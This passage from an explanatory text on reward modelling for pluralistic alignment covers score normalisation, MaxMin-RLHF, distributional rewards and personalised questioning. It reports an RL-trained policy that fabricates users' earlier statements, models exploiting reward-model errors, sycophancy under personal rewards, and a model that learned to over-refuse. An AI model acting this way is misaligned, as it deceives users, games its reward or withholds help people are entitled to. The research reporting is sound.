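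Even when each reward is normalised separately, differences between answers can disappear when the scores are added. Liu and colleagues describe three attempts, two that pass only the first test and one that passes only the second. Each attempt's two normalised scores are equal and opposite, so with equal weights they add up to zero, although the paper claims that GDPO gives these attempts non-zero advantages. The model therefore learns nothing from them about which quality matters more, but training doesn't push it away from either kind of answer.

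Liu and colleagues found that if one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model often concentrates on the easy one regardless of how the rewards are weighted. Giving the easy reward only after the hard one reached a threshold worked better.

*Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues) shows more directly what is lost in the final sum. The reward model writes a corrected version of an answer, and the training program gives each token a positive, negative or zero score depending on whether it matches the correction. In one version of the experiment the policy learned from the separate token scores, and in another from their total. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B after training on safety preferences. Utility is a helpfulness score, given with its standard deviation.

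| Training signal | Utility | Spread of utility | Judged safer than the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | −2.65 | 3.49 | – |
| Ordinary scalar reward | −12.23 | 1.25 | 60% |
| Token scores, added up | −8.22 | 2.92 | 64% |
| Separate token scores | −4.03 | 2.74 | 81% |

With the ordinary reward, the model learned to refuse, and its answers became much less helpful and more uniform in quality. Separate token scores avoided most of this, but adding them up lost about half of the gain in utility. So combining scores into a single number just before the update can bring back much of the problem. But the separate scores also show which words were wrong, so the comparison doesn't test whether separate scores for qualities such as tact and candour would help as much.

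*RISE-RL* (2026) keeps some information about individual criteria in a second training objective, separate from the main reward. Output diversity in creative writing rose by 5.8 percent, a small gain compared with the losses in earlier experiments.

Adding more reward models helps less when they share the same faults. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues combined five reward models and lowered the score when the models disagreed. This reduced the exploitation of individual models' errors, but assistants trained for helpfulness still overused formulaic answer formats that all five models scored highly. A shared bias toward familiar text would presumably survive too. The differences between models could also be arbitrary. Reward models that differed in the random seed used for pretraining ranked different answers first among the same 16 more than half the time.

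### Raising the worst-off group

For disagreement between people, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, learn a reward for each group of raters and try to raise the lowest one. The method doesn't need to know the groups in advance. It starts with two reward models, assigns each rater to the one that better predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on its own raters and repeats. Reinforcement learning then aims for:

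the highest possible value of min over groups g of E[ r_g(y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

At each step, the program finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy on that group's reward. Each update still uses a single scalar reward, but the group it comes from can change from one step to the next.

The best policy under this objective can be a mixture of answers even when β is zero, because the lowest of several averages isn't linear in the policy's probabilities. Suppose the terse, florid and middling raters again value a favourite at 10 and a last choice at 0. If they value a second choice at 2, the best policy for the worst-off group uses each style a third of the time and gives every group an average of 4. If they value a second choice at 6, the best policy always gives the middling answer. Protecting the worst-off group can therefore also produce the compromise that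 critics complain about.

Chakraborty and colleagues first measured how well an ordinary reward model predicts the choices of two groups with different tastes:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

A two-to-one majority was enough to make predictions for the minority worse than chance. The researchers then trained Tulu 2 7B on three pairs of groups. This table shows how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's by the standards of the worse-off group.

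| Training | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| One reward, groups equal in size | 52.0% | 53.7% | 52.6% |
| One reward, groups 10:1 | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |

The gain over the 10:1 model is large, but MaxMin-RLHF seems to have had equal numbers of raters from each group, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. The gain over that row was 0.8 to 5.5 points. The test used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the answers. The program sorted all the simulated raters into the right groups within four rounds, but real people's preferences may not fall into such clear groups.

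Deciding which group is worst off also requires comparing rewards between groups, although each group's zero point is arbitrary. In the Pell Grant example, the information is worth −1 to richer students and 20 to poorer ones, so a chatbot that maximizes the worst-off group's reward never mentions the grant. Adding 30 to all the richer students' rewards doesn't change which responses they prefer, but the chatbot would then always mention the grant.

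### A range of scores instead of one

Siththaranjan and colleagues represent disagreement among raters within the reward model. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores, described by either an average and a variance or probabilities for a fixed set of values. Training maximizes the probability that a score drawn for the answer a rater chose is higher than one drawn for the answer the rater rejected.

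The range can reveal hidden disagreement without labels for who made each judgment. In the average-and-variance version, differences between answers explained 89 percent of the variation in scores on helpfulness comparisons and 77 percent on harmlessness comparisons, but only 53 percent when the researchers combined the two.

A developer can then be cautious and score an answer by a low point in its range. When scored by the bottom hundredth of the range, the distributional model with fixed values preferred the harmful answer in 13.4 percent of jailbreak tests, compared with 25.1 percent for the ordinary combined model. Without cautious scoring, the same distributional model preferred the harmful answer 32.1 percent of the time, so the caution accounts for all of the improvement. The distributional model's accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2 percent with or without cautious scoring,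 slightly below the ordinary model's 68.2 percent. The researchers tested only the reward models and didn't train a chatbot on them.

The same caution may favour bland answers. In the earlier example, the bottom hundredth of the range is 0 for the striking answer, 1 for the pleasant one and 2 for the dull one, so the dull answer gets the highest reward even though it had the lowest average value and Borda count. Mentioning the Pell Grant would score −1, because the rule ignores how much the poorer students gain. A low quantile makes sense when low scores signal danger, but not when they only show that some people dislike a joke.

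### Rewards that know the user

Another option is to give the reward model information about the user as well as the prompt and the answer. A terse rater's preferences then don't count against florid answers written for someone else. Suppose the reward for each user's favourite style is 1 higher than for their second choice, and the three styles start out equally common. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives each user their favourite more than 99.99 percent of the time. Users almost always get an answer worth 10 to them, whereas the best single style averaged 6.4 or 4.6, depending on the value of a second choice.

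The policy needs information about the user's group too. If only the reward model has it, the policy must still produce one distribution of answers for everyone. Of the policies in Brodkey and colleagues' studies, those with this information served the worst-off groups best.

Personal rewards address averaging but not repetition. A user who likes terse prose could still get the same terse café name every day, because the policy maximises a scalar within each group.

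Personal rewards can also increase sycophancy, as user profiles did in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests. A reward fitted to one person's preferences may favor the short answers they like, but it may also favor claims they like to hear, such as that climate change is a hoax. Developers could use personal rewards for style and a shared reward for factual accuracy, but style and accuracy are hard to separate when a user dislikes any answer that contradicts them.

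Training separate rewards for different groups also takes more data. Ten yes-or-no traits define 1,024 groups, so 50,000 comparisons would average only about 49 per group, too few to reliably tell a 60/40 preference from an even split. Broader groups need less data but hide more disagreement. Someone also has to decide which traits count. MaxMin-RLHF infers groups from ratings, which avoids assuming that everyone of the same age or nationality agrees, but developers still choose the number of groups. Users may also not want to tell a college chatbot their income, even if doing so would get them better advice.

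### Three kinds of pluralism

"Serving people with different values" can mean several things. Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three:

- **Overton pluralism** means presenting the range of reasonable answers. Asked about banning cars from a city centre, the model sets out the cyclists' case and the shopkeepers' case.
- **Steerable pluralism** means answering from a particular perspective on request, such as a shopkeeper's.
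- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60 percent of residents support the ban, the model supports it in 60 percent of its answers.

An Overton answer differs from an averaged one because both sides can recognise their own arguments in it. But a model that answered every question this way would seem evasive, especially where the evidence favours one side. Distributional pluralism suits simulated opinion surveys, but a student who asked about grants would get advice chosen at random. Personal rewards mainly help with steerable pluralism.

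These aims need different tests. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compared models' survey answers with those of real groups, which measures part of distributional pluralism. The PrefDisco benchmark (2026) comes closer to testing steerable pluralism because it scores the same answer differently for users with different preferences. Testing Overton pluralism requires checking which views an answer covers, which can't be determined from how similar its wording is to that of other answers.

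### Eight users, the same questions

Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B to ask five questions about a user's preferences. GPT-4.1 then wrote an answer to suit the predicted preferences, and Llama's only reward was a score for how well that answer matched what the user wanted.

In one medical task, the trained policy asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions, about hands-on verification, storytelling and error prevention. None of these topics mattered to any of the users. Each user answered four of the five questions with "I don't have a strong preference", but the policy didn't change its approach. Bose and colleagues blame the single reward at the end, which doesn't show which questions were useful.

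Their alternative, CAPE, uses complete preference profiles to learn which preferences go together. If a user rejects a conversational tone, for example, it infers that they may want formal definitions and asks about those next. It uses a simple statistical model with about 12,000 parameters. The table shows how well the final answers matched users' preferences, on a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is one written with the user's full profile.

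| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average profile, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| GRPO | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

On three of the four sets of tasks, GRPO did worse than a method that assumed every user had average preferences. That method did surprisingly well, so an answer designed for the average user isn't always poor.

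The evidence for collapse is strongest in mathematics. When two users gave different answers to the same question, the untrained model changed its next question 29 percent of the time, and the GRPO policy never did. On the other three sets, the rate was about the same or slightly higher after training, so reinforcement learning mostly failed to teach the model to adapt there.

CAPE's advantage came mainly from having learned which preferences tend to occur together, since it closed 24 percent of the remaining gap after five questions and still closed 21 percent when it chose them at random. Training it requires complete profiles, which are hard to collect from real people. All the users in these tests were simulated, and they answered briefly without volunteering information. With more talkative simulated users, the GRPO policy learned to make up earlier statements by the user, and the simulated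 users accepted them.
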